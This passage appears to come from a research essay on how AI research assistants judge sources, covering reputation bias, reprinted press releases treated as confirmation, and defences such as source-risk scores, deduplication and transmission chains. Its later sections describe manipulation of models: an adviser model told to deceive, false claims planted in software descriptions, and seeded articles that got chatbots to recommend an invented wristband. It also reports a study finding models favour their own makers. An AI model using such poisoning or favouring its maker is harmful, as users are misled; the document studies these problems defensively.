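| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.03 to 0.19 | 0.20 to 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | −0.01 to 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.15 |

The ranges cover four wordings of the prompt. The extra sentence raised the correlation in all 12 combinations of model and wording, significantly in eight, but never brought it close to the controlled result. Transcript length also seemed to matter. Even with the extra sentence, in ten of 12 comparisons the models agreed better with the rational listener on the shortest quarter of transcripts than on the longest quarter. In the other two, both correlations were practically zero. Assistants usually read pages much longer than a sponsor's message.

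The low correlation suggests that a model's opinion of a product barely depended on its own opinion of the speaker's motives. An assistant with this weakness could correctly identify a page as an advertisement and then fail to use that fact. The correlation doesn't show that the models believed the advertisements, however, because a model that gave every advertised product nearly the same poor rating would have discounted all of them and still scored near zero. Every speaker in the videos was also a paid promoter, so their motives probably varied less than in the controlled experiment, and a narrow range tends to lower a correlation. The transcripts also described the products, which a sensible listener would consider along with the speaker's motives.

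Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did worse in the controlled experiment. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini scored about 0.7 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.33. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when it was the one receiving the recommendation, but −0.14 when it was advising a user, as a research assistant does. All these models are now old.

Newer models show a similar gap between what they can judge and what they do. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky et al., 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra. In one task, a model chose among real online listings for the same item, one of them a scam, while a second model offered suggestions. When the researchers told the second model to mislead the first, success fell by an average of 46 percentage points. Yet across the study's three kinds of task, models could reliably tell good suggestions from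 harmful ones when they had to rate the value of the suggested action first.

The study used only ten shopping tasks, and the adviser knew the right answer, so it could deceive more effectively than most salespeople. Robinson and colleagues also built a procedure that uses the model's own ratings to update its trust in the adviser, then decides whether to follow the advice. This helped the models return to the performance they had without advice, while keeping most of the benefit of good advice. A research assistant could similarly score the motive behind each page before reading its claims, then apply that score when writing.

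### Familiar outlets and shops

Other 2026 studies used the names of real sources, so a model's answers could reflect what it had learned about them in training. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models, most of them small, two versions of the same news story under different outlets' names and asked which had higher journalistic standards. The larger models showed strong preferences and mostly agreed with each other.

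The researchers then used real articles on 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that presents left, centre and right coverage of the same event. Swapping the outlets' names changed which articles the models selected, although the text stayed the same. The models selected right-leaning stories more often when the stories carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it.

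Some of these preferences were sensible. Models picked papers labelled as from the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time when the subject was medicine and 19% when it was computer vision. Others depended on superficial details. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when it was identified by its full name, but in 53% when it was identified by its X handle. Khan and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this by impersonating a trusted brand.

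The models in these experiments chose among a few prepared items. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) instead let 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, run their own searches for products, hotels and academic papers. The researchers compared items that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the results. Every model favoured some websites and avoided others in all three fields.

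They next looked at pairs in which one item met one more of the user's requirements than the other, counting only cases where the model selected exactly one of them. When both items came from neutral websites, the typical model picked the worse one 19% of the time. This rose to 68% when the worse item came from a favoured website and the better one from a disfavoured website, and fell to 2% when the websites were swapped. The source's name therefore often outweighed a real difference in quality.

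The websites might still have differed in ways the requirements didn't cover, so Song and colleagues swapped the displayed sources but kept each item's title and description the same. In every field, all 12 models selected the same item more often when it appeared under a favoured source's name. The difference ranged from 2.5 to 65 percentage points and was largest for shopping.

Part of the explanation may be that models use the source as a shortcut for judging quality. The researchers trained three small models to choose the better of two products, each labelled with an invented shop name. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the training examples, the models later chose that shop's product 70 to 75% of the time over an equally good one from the other shop. When each shop had the better product in half the examples, the models showed no preference.

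The shortcut was more common when information was missing. When a shopper asked for a low price and neither listing gave a price, some agents reasoned that the favoured shop usually had low prices. Adding the same acceptable price to both listings made five models choose the favoured shop less often, by 3 to 28 points. For a new technology, the missing information is usually an independent test. A model could rely on the maker's reputation instead and treat a famous carmaker's untested battery as better supported than Donut Lab's, though none of these experiments tested this.

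An assistant may also favour the company that built it. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) asked 21 models about 206 negative news stories concerning the seven companies that built them. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own company's controversies more favourably than other models did. The study found no such evidence for Alibaba, Meta or Google. It did not test product claims, but someone asking whether an AI company's new product works would do well to ask a different company's assistant too.

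### A good name and an interest in the claim

These experiments mostly measure the effect of a source's reputation, which applies across subjects, whereas a commercial interest depends on the particular claim. Donut Lab is the best source for the battery's price, but it has a commercial interest in claims about the battery's lifespan. A respected newspaper gains nothing if the battery works, but an article that reprints the press release still repeats the claims of a company that does. A model could therefore rank all these sources correctly by reputation without accounting for who benefits from a claim.

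A journal's prestige is very weak evidence that nobody involved in a paper had a commercial interest, so it is easy to mistake a published paper for an independent source. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that industry ties were common in academic journals. When they also considered reviewers and editors, they estimated that only one in five of the high-profile social media papers had stayed independent of industry from start to finish.

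Models also struggle to identify sources that are simply poor. In *RAGCap-Bench*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models to find every less credible source in a set of search results. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got the complete answer right 35% of the time, and the best model did so 40% of the time. These rates understate ordinary performance because the researchers removed questions on which all the models they tried agreed. With partial credit, scores ranged from 66% to 84%.

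A better system would assess each page in relation to the question. Zhou, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, propose rating a page from 0 to 1 on four features: its incentive or material relationship to the subject (I), how strongly it advocates one side (A), how poorly it discloses the relationship (O) and how independent it appears (P). The overall score is:

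S = (I × A × O × P)^(1/4)

A "best batteries" list that earns a commission on every sale might score 1 for incentive, 1 for advocacy, 0.5 for poor disclosure and 0.75 for apparent independence. Its overall score would be 0.78, well above Zhou and colleagues' threshold of 0.5. A press release that openly names the company would score 0 for poor disclosure and so 0 overall, because the formula multiplies the feature scores. The formula therefore flags sources that disguise their interests but not sources that state them openly.

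That is reasonable for a person reading the press release, who can see which company issued it, but riskier for an assistant, which may drop the company's name while summarizing. *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (2026) therefore treats finding a relationship and explaining it in the answer as separate tasks.

In a pilot with 200 real pages, 55% of those retrieved for product questions scored at least 0.5, as did 55% for software questions, 24% for political questions, and 20% for health, finance and local services. These figures are rough because each field had only five questions and only one person rated each page, but they suggest that disguised interests are most common among pages retrieved for the kinds of question a buyer would ask.

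### Labels in the text

The simplest remedy is to tell the model who is making a claim. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, tested this with programs that choose between two software packages from a public catalogue. One publisher's description included a false statement about the rival package, for example that its developers had stopped work on it, but no instructions to the model or hidden text. In a main test with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the researchers tried flagging the statement in several ways, and also deleting it.

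| What the model saw | Cases in which the false claim won | Honest choices changed |
|---|---|---|
| Description attributed to its publisher | 72 of 72 | 6.2% |
| Attribution plus a general warning | 51 of 72 | 9.3% |
| Warning placed around the statement itself | 3 of 72 | 2.8% |
| Statement deleted | 0 of 72 | 2.6% |

When the claim was only attributed to its publisher, the model repeated the attribution and then reasoned as if the claim were true. With a valid digital signature attached, which proves only who published a package, the model still went with the false claim 69 times out of 72, and in half its answers it cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. This is the same error as reading a battery's transport-safety certificate as proof that the battery will last.

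Other models may do better. When Louck and colleagues had agents call an installation tool, GPT-5.5 never chose the dishonest publisher's package, while Claude Opus 5 chose it in 43 of 72 cases. The researchers did not test labels on those two models, so we can't conclude that labels never work. But a developer who adds "source: company website" to each page should check that the answers change.

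The wording of an instruction also matters. When Song and colleagues told models that a shop's web address had no relation to its prices, it made almost no difference. Telling them that the disfavoured shop was usually cheap reduced the preference for its competitor by 7 to 23 points, but this replaces one assumption with another, and the developer must already know which shop the model disfavours. Telling a model what to do seems to work better than telling it what to ignore. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritize price among Amazon sellers, it chose the cheapest offer 70% of the time, up from 48%. So "find out who paid for the test" may be a more useful instruction than "don't trust companies".

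Developers can also train models to use labels. Schuster and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Pan and colleagues, credibility-aware generation, which trains a model to use information about each source's credibility as it writes. Someone must supply that information. If the ratings reflect only a source's general reputation, a model that follows them will not account for whether the source stands to gain from a particular claim.

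### Filtering and weighting

An assistant could instead remove interested pages before the model reads them. In the pilot by Zhou and colleagues, removing every page that scored 0.5 or more kept 62% of the evidence, with higher-ranked pages weighted more heavily, and lowering the threshold to 0.4 kept only 46%. The pilot did not test whether the remaining pages would produce better answers. Some of the lost evidence could be valuable, such as a laboratory report hosted on a company's website, so Zhou and colleagues also allow an assistant to keep a page and state its commercial relationship next to each claim.

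A stricter approach is to search only an approved collection. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) explains that a service can trust the sources in such a collection, but the collection cannot cover every question. This is a particular problem for new technologies, because the first independent test may come from a laboratory that nobody has approved yet.

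Reliability-weighted retrieval keeps more sources and weights each by its estimated reliability. Khan and colleagues cite a 2024 system by Hwang and colleagues that uses estimates of source reliability to guide a model's answers. How well any such system works depends on where the estimates come from and how it combines them.

For example, suppose three newspapers report that a battery works and one laboratory reports that it doesn't. If each newspaper is right 80% of the time and the laboratory 98% of the time, whether or not the battery works, each newspaper's report multiplies the odds that it works by 4. The three together multiply the odds by 64, and the laboratory's report divides them by 49. Starting from even odds, a system that treated all four reports as independent would put the odds that the battery works at about 1.3 to 1.

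If all three newspapers relied on one press release, they should count as one source, which makes the odds about 12 to 1 against the battery (4 to 49). Accurate reliability estimates alone would not have corrected the answer, because the system also had to account for the newspapers' shared source. Estimating reliability from how often sources agree would increase the error, since every reprint of the press release would make the others look more reliable.

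### Who may testify about whom

Louck and colleagues propose a rule, which they call standing, that filters claims by who makes them and whom they concern, without judging whether they are true. A publisher may make claims about its own package but not a competitor's, and an organization that the catalogue designates as an authority may make claims about the matters in its charge. The system reads each description, identifies whom each claim concerns, and removes any claim its author had no standing to make.

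In the main comparison, this protection stopped 130 of 131 false claims that had succeeded without it and changed none of 348 honest choices. On 13 further models, false claims won 50.7% of decisions without protection and 10.3% after the system removed the offending sentences. The check flagged six of 645 pairs of ordinary listings. Some of these contained real comparisons by honest publishers, such as a statement that their package runs faster than another.

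The rule has a serious gap for someone investigating a new technology, because a company always has standing to praise its own product. The rule would keep Donut Lab's figure of 100,000 cycles. It would remove the Svolt chairman's remark that the battery's energy density was impossible, which seems fair, since the remark came from a rival who had tested nothing. But applied literally, the rule would also remove VTT's measurements, because they too concern someone else's product, unless someone had designated VTT as an authority on batteries. It would likewise have kept Theranos's claims about its blood tests and removed the Mount Sinai team's comparison.

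Louck and colleagues designed the rule for catalogues, where the operator knows who published each entry and can appoint authorities. The open web has no such operator, and a page may not show who paid for it. A version for technology claims would also have to distinguish between types of claim. It could treat a company as an authority on its product's price and specifications, but a claim that the product works would need support from someone who controlled a test. The assistant would have to read the test report to find out who controlled it.

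### Critics without a reputation

All these remedies risk leading an assistant to dismiss a critic who is right but unknown. Schuster and colleagues, who regard trust in institutions as generally good, acknowledge that companies can lobby or capture institutions, and that on some subjects individuals from marginalized groups are more credible than the official view. A ranking with newspapers above individuals would have placed Theranos's favourable press coverage above the account of Erika Cheung, the laboratory associate who had watched its machine fail. In the battery example, an assistant unfamiliar with the laboratory might assume it was right only 60% of the time, and would then side with the newspapers even after counting their shared press release only once.

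Ignoring reputation would also cause problems. Most unknown critics have no inside knowledge, and some have a product to sell or shares to short. Institutions, including a newspaper and a federal agency, also helped expose Theranos. Reputation is a reasonable guide when an assistant has no other information about a source. It should matter much less once the assistant has opened a report that shows who supplied the sample, what the laboratory measured and who decided to publish.

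There is some evidence that models rely less on a source when the page answers the question, but this doesn't reliably protect them. When Louck and colleagues told a model to decide by a star rating displayed on the page, false claims about competing products changed only 4 of 59 choices. When they told another model to choose the software package with the more recent release date, which was also displayed, it still followed the false claim 45 times out of 72. In an experiment by Song and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B chose the favoured shop's product about 94% of the time even when both listings had identical prices.

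## Whether models mistake copies for confirmation

An assistant that judges each source sensibly can still overestimate the evidence if several of its sources repeat one another, like the reader who counted one announcement forty times. This mistake is harder to avoid because most copies carry a name other than the company's.

### How one press release becomes many pages

Some outlets print a press release word for word. A news agency may turn it into a story that dozens of newspapers reprint, and newspapers with the same owner share articles. Other outlets license the article through syndication, and some reporters reword it. The resulting pages have different headlines, bylines and wording, but all their claims about the product's performance come from the company.

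*A Compromised Fourth Estate?* (Lewis, Williams and Franklin, 2008) traced the origins of 2,207 domestic news items that five British newspapers published over two weeks in 2006. Of these, 30% repeated copy from news agencies or other media almost verbatim, and another 19% relied mainly on such copy. Only 1% credited an agency, while 72% carried a journalist's name. Nearly one in five items came mainly or wholly from public relations material. For example, a Daily Mail article on a new hay fever vaccine reproduced a press release from the drug company Cytos without adding any reporting.

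A press release can also reach a newspaper through an agency. Reporters at the Press Association, the main British agency for domestic news, complained of writing up to ten stories a day, which made them dependent on pre-packaged material. An assistant that traces an article to an agency may therefore still not have found the original source, a company's press release.

The public relations figure is probably too low because Lewis and colleagues counted only links they could verify. Their sample also left out the newspapers' business sections, where many product launches appear, so the rate for technology claims could be quite different.

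*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) used software to look for copying in 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019. The software found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the full collection and so left out many of the matching articles. Most groups of copies involved just two outlets, but 165 involved more than ten.

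Few of these copies reproduced press releases. In a labelled sample of 150 matched pairs, 52 shared an agency story, 40 came from newspapers with the same owner, 22 were syndicated, 8 reproduced a press release or statement, and one was a republished article. The other 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages. So the 18.9% describes news copying in general and can't be used to estimate how often outlets reprint promotion.

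Differences in method may explain why there were only eight pairs, when Lewis and colleagues traced one in five stories to public relations. They compared facts and quotations by hand, whereas the software links two articles only if much of their wording matches, so it would miss a release that each reporter had rewritten. Each pair also received a single label, so an agency story that began as a press release could count only as an agency story.

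### Three copies of an invented claim

Metales and colleagues then tested whether language models treat copies as confirmation. They made up 80 false claims about invented people, such as that someone called Ta Tasken was born in Lima, so the answers could not be in the models' training data. They gave a model each claim with no report, one report or several. Each report was a single sentence under the name of an invented outlet. They told the model to act as a careful fact-checker and answer true or false.

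None of the four models accepted more than 1% of the claims without a report. With reports, the share of false claims they accepted was:

| What the model saw | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Three identical reports, three outlets | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Three identical reports, one outlet | 0.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
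| Ten identical reports, ten outlets | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Three identical reports and a note that they share one source | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Three differently worded reports, three outlets | 0.34 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Three differently worded reports and a note that they are rewrites of one story | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.36 |

Three reprints were enough for the two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, to accept most of the claims, and a note about the shared source made no significant difference for either. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report, so copies could increase its acceptance only slightly.

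Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with identical text. Its rise from 0.64 to 0.76 could be due to chance, and it accepted no claims when given the note. But it accepted every claim presented in three different wordings. Different wording shows only that someone rewrote the sentence, as happens with press releases.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also overcorrected in response to the note. Three reprints of one story provide about as much evidence as one report, so acceptance should have fallen back to around 0.64. Instead, the model rejected every claim, including true ones about invented people. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the claim. A developer who labels a group of pages "one source" could therefore make a model reject a company's accurate claims.

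A high acceptance rate can be reasonable here, since newspapers usually report a person's birthplace correctly. The models had no other evidence about the invented people, so they accepted true and false claims at nearly the same rates. The error is that acceptance rose when the models saw three copies of a report instead of one. When Metales and colleagues let phi4 answer "unsure", it did so for 68% of the claims after one report, but labeled 96% of them true after three copies.

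All four models are much less capable than today's best, and the reports were far simpler than real articles. Real articles may contain clues such as "the company said", which could make copying easier to notice.

### Repeated, reworded and separate evidence

In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) asked four models disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, then gave them up to ten documents opposing their first answer. To compare rewording with separate evidence, Naphade used either paraphrases of a single web page or different web pages.

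Paraphrases changed the answer more often than distinct documents did in all four models, by 6 to 12 percentage points. For DeepSeek-R1-8B, the rate was 76.5% with paraphrases and 67.6% with distinct documents. With only one or two documents, however, distinct evidence worked better on Llama 3.1 70B, and when models did change their answers, it took fewer distinct documents than paraphrases on average. A language model wrote the paraphrases, so they may have changed more answers simply because they were clearer than the scraped web pages.

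Naphade also started some trials with one document on each side. In those trials, repetition had less effect, and Llama 3.1 70B gave more weight to distinct documents, though the smaller models didn't do so consistently. This is a reason for an assistant to search for a dissenting page before it reads many favourable ones.

Exact repetition had much less effect in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026). Nine open models solved arithmetic problems while a calculator tool reported a wrong answer once, twice, four times or eight times. Kawada and Kellis measured how far these reports shifted each model's odds toward the wrong answer, on a logarithmic scale. For Llama 3.1 8B, the shift was 15.5 after one report and 14.9 after eight. Gemma 4 E4B had the largest increase, from 22.6 to 28.6, but counting every report in full would have multiplied the shift by eight.

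A second message did add to the persuasive effect if it wasn't an exact repeat. When both messages were equally persuasive alone, the second added roughly 30 to 60% of the first one's effect, depending on the model.

These models discounted repetition, but they weren't sceptical. A single unverified message produced a shift of 15.5, which multiplies the odds by about five million. As with Gemini 2.5 Flash, that left little room for a copy to increase their belief. A research assistant that doesn't respond to repeated press releases may therefore have already been convinced by the first one.

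### What explains the different results

The studies disagree partly because they differ in how many sources the model could see. In Kawada and Kellis's experiment, the repeated output came from a single tool. The closest condition in Metales and colleagues' study used three identical reports from one outlet, which Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted no more than a single report. When the same text appeared under three outlets' names, it persuaded Llama 3.2 in most cases. However, phi4 also responded to repetition from a single outlet. So did the models in Schuster and colleagues' study, which preferred the government's figures until a table from one social media user was repeated.

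The wording of copies also matters, but its effect varies by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Naphade's models treated paraphrases as additional support, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did this much more with paraphrases than with identical copies. Llama 3.2 did the reverse, accepting 71% of claims when the reports were identical and 34% when they were varied.

Stronger models can weigh dependent reports correctly if they are told how the reports depend on each other. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gave models six reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time. The three reports from a source were independent in some cases, partly dependent in others, and exact copies in the rest. The prompt disclosed all of this, so the researchers could calculate the correct probability.

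For partly dependent reports, they cite a formula that Clemen and Winkler derived for numerical estimates with equally large, normally distributed errors:

effective number of reports = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Here k is the number of reports and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, every report counts in full, and if ρ is 1, all of them together count as one. Forty reports with a correlation of 0.5 count as 40 ÷ 20.5, or just under two independent reports, and adding more at the same correlation would never bring the total above two.

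Yes-or-no reports needed a slightly different calculation, in which three agreeing reports from one source, with a correlation of 0.3, should count as 1.70 independent reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave them almost exactly that weight. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three exact copies as 2.9 reports, and GPT-6 Luna mostly stuck to the starting probability. The two accurate models are larger, but size may not be the main cause of their accuracy, because they also reasoned before answering, while the researchers ran the other two without reasoning.

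These results suggest that today's best models can probably discount copies. But Shao and colleagues told the models how the reports depended on each other, and web pages rarely provide that information. None of these experiments tested whether a current research assistant would discover that the full articles it was reading came from one press release.

### Showing one page per group

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction perfectly. But when a source's reports were independent, following it gave their previously accurate probabilities a root-mean-square error of about 21 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 did better with the instruction when the reports were copies and worse when they were independent. Small models may ignore such guidance, as phi4 and Llama 3.2 ignored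 the note about a shared source.

Metales and colleagues instead removed the copies before the model saw them. Their software breaks the opening of each article into overlapping sequences of five words and compares the sets of sequences from two articles, A and B:

similarity = sequences in both A and B ÷ sequences in either

If two articles have 100 sequences each and share 80, their similarity is 80 ÷ 120, or 0.67. The software links articles with a similarity of 0.6 or above, groups the linked articles, and shows the model only the earliest article from each group.

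This caught 92% of reprints that the researchers had lightly edited, but none of 200 articles that phi4 had reworded. They therefore added a second test, which extracts the names, dates, figures and quotations from each article:

novelty = items in the later article that are missing from the earlier one ÷ all items in the later article

A score below 0.4 marks the later article as a copy. This threshold caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports. When phi4 also added a few made-up details to make its rewrites look original, the test caught 74%.

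The researchers inserted true and false claims into 15,084 real news articles and ran both tests before asking a model to judge each claim. The table shows the share of claims the model accepted.

| Kind of claim | phi4, shown every report | phi4, shown one per group | Llama 3.2, shown every report | Llama 3.2, shown one per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |
| Copied lies | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
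| Reworded lies | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Reworded lies with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| Lies from two colluding sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |

The results for copied lies look better than they should, because the researchers had used the same software to find those groups of copies. In an earlier simulation that used the 92% detection rate, phi4 still accepted 33% of copied lies. The results for reworded lies don't have this problem.

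Removing copies lowered the share of true claims that phi4 accepted by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2's share fell by about 10 points, almost a third of the true claims it had been accepting. Outlets reprint true stories too, and Llama 3.2 had been accepting many of them because of the repetition. This drop would matter less for an assistant that can answer "not yet confirmed" than for one that must choose between true and false.

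Simply counting the groups didn't work well. In the simulation, a rule that accepted any claim found in two groups passed 57% of copied lies and only half of the true claims. If the software catches each copy 92% of the time, it has a 57% chance of missing at least one of ten, and the missed copy looks like a second source. A company can therefore make a lie more likely to pass by issuing more copies.

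The method's biggest weakness for technology claims is that it often fails to recognise ordinary journalistic rewrites as copies. The novelty test recognised only 17% of 63 pairs of articles that came from the same source but had been reworked by people in the normal way. An article with ten names and figures, three of them new, would score 0.3 and count as a copy of the press release. If the reporter added an analyst's name, a competitor and a market forecast, the score would rise to 6 ÷ 13, or 0.46, and the article would count as a new source even though nobody had tested the product.

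Mistaking an independent report for a copy could be worse than mistaking a copy for confirmation. The novelty test compares names and figures but not the claims made about them, so it can't distinguish a confirmation from a denial. A short article reporting that a battery failed a test might repeat most of the names and figures in the launch announcement. The software could then group the two and show only the company's announcement because it came first. An assistant could reduce this risk by checking each group for contradictions and reports of tests before hiding any page.

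### Discounting likely copiers

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, developed a method for detecting copying even when the wording differs. It belongs to truth discovery, the field of estimating which values are true and which sources are accurate. Their main insight was that shared mistakes are much better evidence of copying than shared truths, because careful sources often reach the same right answer independently but rarely make the same mistake.

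The method adds up a discounted vote from every source that gives a particular value:

vote for a value = sum of A′(s) × I(s) over the sources s that give it

A′(s) = ln[n × A(s) ÷ (1 − A(s))]

I(s) = product of [1 − c × P(s, t)] over the sources t already counted

A(s) is the source's estimated accuracy, and n is the number of possible wrong values. P(s, t) is the probability that one of the two sources copies from the other, and c is the share of a copier's values that are copied. The method starts with rough estimates, calculates the votes, uses the winning values to revise the accuracy and copying estimates, and repeats until the results settle.

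For example, suppose three websites give a battery's weight as 40 kg and two give it as 48 kg. The three also give the same wrong voltage and the same three correct specifications, while the other two get all four right. If sources err 20% of the time, each fact has ten possible wrong values, and copiers copy 80% of what they publish, then each shared correct value multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, and the shared error multiplies them by about 40.

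If the odds of copying start at 1 to 4, they rise to about 17 to 1 for any two of the three websites, or a probability of 95%. The first of them counts as one vote, the second as 0.24 and the third as 0.06, for a total of 1.30. The same calculation gives the other two a 34% chance of copying and a total of 1.73. So 48 kg wins, although a simple majority would have chosen 40 kg. (The example gives all five websites equal accuracy, so A′ doesn't affect the comparison.)

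This method works best when sources have published many facts that they could get wrong in different ways, such as listings of books or flights. Coverage of a new technology may contain only a few checkable facts, and if those are correct in the press release, copying them leaves almost no trace. If most pages repeat a false figure, the method may also initially treat it as true and fail to recognize the shared error.

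The method also needs sources that disagree. Only Donut Lab has published a figure for how long its battery lasts, so its claim of 100,000 cycles would win the vote no matter how heavily the method discounted copies. A research assistant needs to report that the figure comes from a single source, because the result of the vote may not show this.

More generally, *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) finds that when several AI agents rely on the same representation of a problem, no statistic computed from their answers can tell a correct consensus from a wrong one. Methods that estimate error rates without knowing the right answers typically assume that sources' errors are independent given the truth. Coverage of a product launch violates that assumption because articles that rely on the same press release repeat its mistakes.

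### Tracing the chain of transmission

An assistant could record how each claim reached it instead of inferring copying from the text. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) adapts a method that Muslim scholars developed for sayings attributed to the Prophet Muhammad. They recorded each saying with the full chain of people who had passed it on, and graded every person for honesty and accuracy. A chain could be no more reliable than its least reliable member, but independent chains could raise a saying's grade.

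In Raja's version, the chain includes the original source and every program that extracted, summarized, or rewrote the claim. The system grades each one, gives the chain the lowest grade, and separately checks whether the claim contradicts established knowledge. It then publishes the claim, sends it to a person for review, or holds it back.

For the battery, a chain might run from Donut Lab to an agency, then to a newspaper, and then to the assistant's notes. Forty chains that start with Donut Lab would count as one. VTT's measurement of energy density would have a different chain, but that chain should also record that Donut Lab supplied the cell, or the two could look completely independent.

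Raja tested the system on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks. It held back every claim whose chain included a source it had rejected, though this mostly shows that the software followed its own rule. In a harder test, the system had to work out the sources' grades from past errors. It got three of four right but missed the source with the highest error rate, because that source appeared too rarely in the sample. The same could happen with a start-up that has made only one claim. In a comparison with a simpler method, the system never published more than 4.8% of the claims, so Raja reports that comparison as inconclusive.

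A larger difficulty is that web articles rarely show the full chain of sources behind a claim. A system can record the steps its own programs take, but it has no record of a reporter using a press release unless the article discloses it, and only 1% of the stories that Lewis and colleagues examined credited a news agency. Metales and colleagues suggest looking for agency credits, common ownership, publication times and shared errors. For instance, an article published an hour after the announcement could hardly include a new test of battery life.

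### Agreement without copying

Two sources can also agree to promote the same false claim without copying from each other. Removing copies made almost no difference in Metales and colleagues' experiment, where phi4 accepted 62% of such claims before the removal and 61% after. Under Dong and colleagues' method, the two sources would look like honest ones because they differ on most facts and share one answer. Raja states that collusion is out of scope.

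The coordinated pages can mislead a model without stating the false claim. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, had a model arrange true fragments about news events into social media posts that suggested an unproven rumour. In one example, the posts reported a count of 13 people at a café siege, and a model concluded that there were 13 hostages. Overall, 12 of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. Some of the rumours may have been true, but the posts didn't prove them.

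Running the models repeatedly didn't solve the problem. Hu and colleagues ran each model five times on the same posts, then either took a majority vote or had another model judge all five reports. Acceptance stayed above 50% with both methods. The five reports weren't independent confirmation, since the same model had produced them all from the same posts.

A product launch could have a similar effect without any deception. One page might accurately report that a national laboratory tested a battery, another that the battery passed safety certification, and a third that a motorcycle maker had ordered it. An assistant might combine these into the claim that independent tests had confirmed the battery's lifespan, although none of the pages reported a lifespan test.

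Hu and colleagues improved the models' accuracy by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points by first checking whether any single post directly supported the claim and telling the model the result. They tested this on news rumours, but the same check suits technology claims. An assistant can check whether any page reports a measurement of the battery's lifespan, and who took the measurement. If no page reports one, the number of pages that agree with the claim doesn't matter.

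## What happens when promotional evidence is fabricated

An assistant that looks for a measurement instead of counting pages can still give a wrong answer if someone invented the measurement. In 2026 a reporter and a television broadcaster each showed that a small amount of invented material can change a chatbot's answer. Researchers have since measured how often this works when they control what the assistant finds.

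### A hot-dog champion and an invented wristband

In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his own website. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that the article took 20 minutes to write. Within a day, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, while Anthropic's Claude did not.

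The topic made this easy. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that almost nobody searches for it, so Germain had no competition. A product with a new name is in a similar position at first.

Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, then tried and failed to take the title with an article about a later contest in Paris. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain guesses that she failed because more pages mentioned his claim by then, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false. If he is right, the correction helped the false claim persist. This is only one anecdote, and Germain couldn't remember whether the chatbot was Google's or ChatGPT.

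On March 15, the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) showed a commercial version of the trick in its annual consumer-rights programme. The Chinese news site Huanqiu carried CCTV's account as *3·15晚会曝光!有人向AI“投毒”,你搜索的答案可能是广告*. An industry insider bought a program for generative engine optimization (GEO) on a shopping site, invented a smart wristband called Apollo-9, and had the program write and post articles about it. Two hours later, when asked about Apollo-9 by name, a chatbot used one article posted that morning as its source, praised the wristband's "quantum entanglement sensing" and recommended it to middle-aged and older users.

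The second part of the demonstration is more worrying because the insider's question did not mention Apollo-9. Over three days, the insider posted 11 articles disguised as expert reviews, industry rankings and a user's review. When the insider then asked for a good health wristband, two chatbots put Apollo-9 near the top of their lists.

CCTV did not name those two chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *China Probe*, and it did not report how many others the insider had tried, so the demonstration gives no success rate. It shows that a chatbot can recommend a product whose advertised features, such as "black hole-level" battery life, should have revealed that it was fake. Some users still received the recommendation a day after the broadcast, according to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026), though most chatbots have since labeled the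 wristband fake.

### Companies that rank themselves first

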